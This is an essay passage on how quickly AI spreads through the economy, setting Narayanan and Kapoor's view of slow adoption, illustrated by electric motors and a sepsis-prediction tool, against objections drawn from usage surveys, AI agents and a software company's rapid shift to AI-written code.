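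Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that announcements often conflate. Researchers invent a method, such as the transformer. Companies build products with it. Individuals and organizations start using the products. Finally, organizations change their work, and governments their laws, to make good use of them. The stages proceed at different speeds, and a breakthrough in the first does not necessarily make the last happen sooner.

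Electric motors are their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine and retrained their workers. By this account, a better model alone could not supply what the technology chief in the study by He and colleagues was asking for.

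Safety concerns also slow adoption. A hospital has to know how often a system fails and who is responsible when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the program, it missed two-thirds of cases. After enough such failures, hospitals and regulators demand better evidence, which takes time to collect.

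This position matches Marcus's on reliability but does not depend on his theory of why networks fail. Even if there were no limit to how capable a model could become, customers would still have to trust it and fit it into their work. This could also explain why benchmark scores rise quickly while profits hardly move. But the same would happen if the models were not good enough, and surveys of adoption cannot separate the two explanations.

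One objection is that AI is already spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the use of generative AI at almost 53 per cent of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, ahead of the personal computer and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that earlier figures of this kind count anyone who has tried the technology, however briefly. In a 2024 survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. People could also use ChatGPT on devices they already owned, while the first buyers of personal computers had to spend thousands of dollars.

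Agents strengthen the objection because they can use a company's existing programs, read its documents and write any missing software, whereas a factory owner had to rebuild the factory for electric motors. An improved version of an agent can also replace the old one overnight for every customer. Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, argued in 2025 that people do not wait for their institutions to adopt AI, and that many doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using it on their own initiative. The workers in NANDA's survey who used personal tools did the same.

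The company studied by He and colleagues gives some support to both sides. In little more than a year, its developers went from writing almost everything themselves to having AI write about 90 per cent of their changes, far faster than factories adopted electric motors. They still needed months of practice to double their output. When people could no longer review all the new code, the company let automated reviewers take over much of the checking without waiting for a slow reorganization. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI, so they would have to explain why this company reduced human supervision so quickly. But a hospital cannot undo a missed cancer the way a software company can undo a bad change within minutes, so the speed of adoption may differ as much between industries as between technologies.
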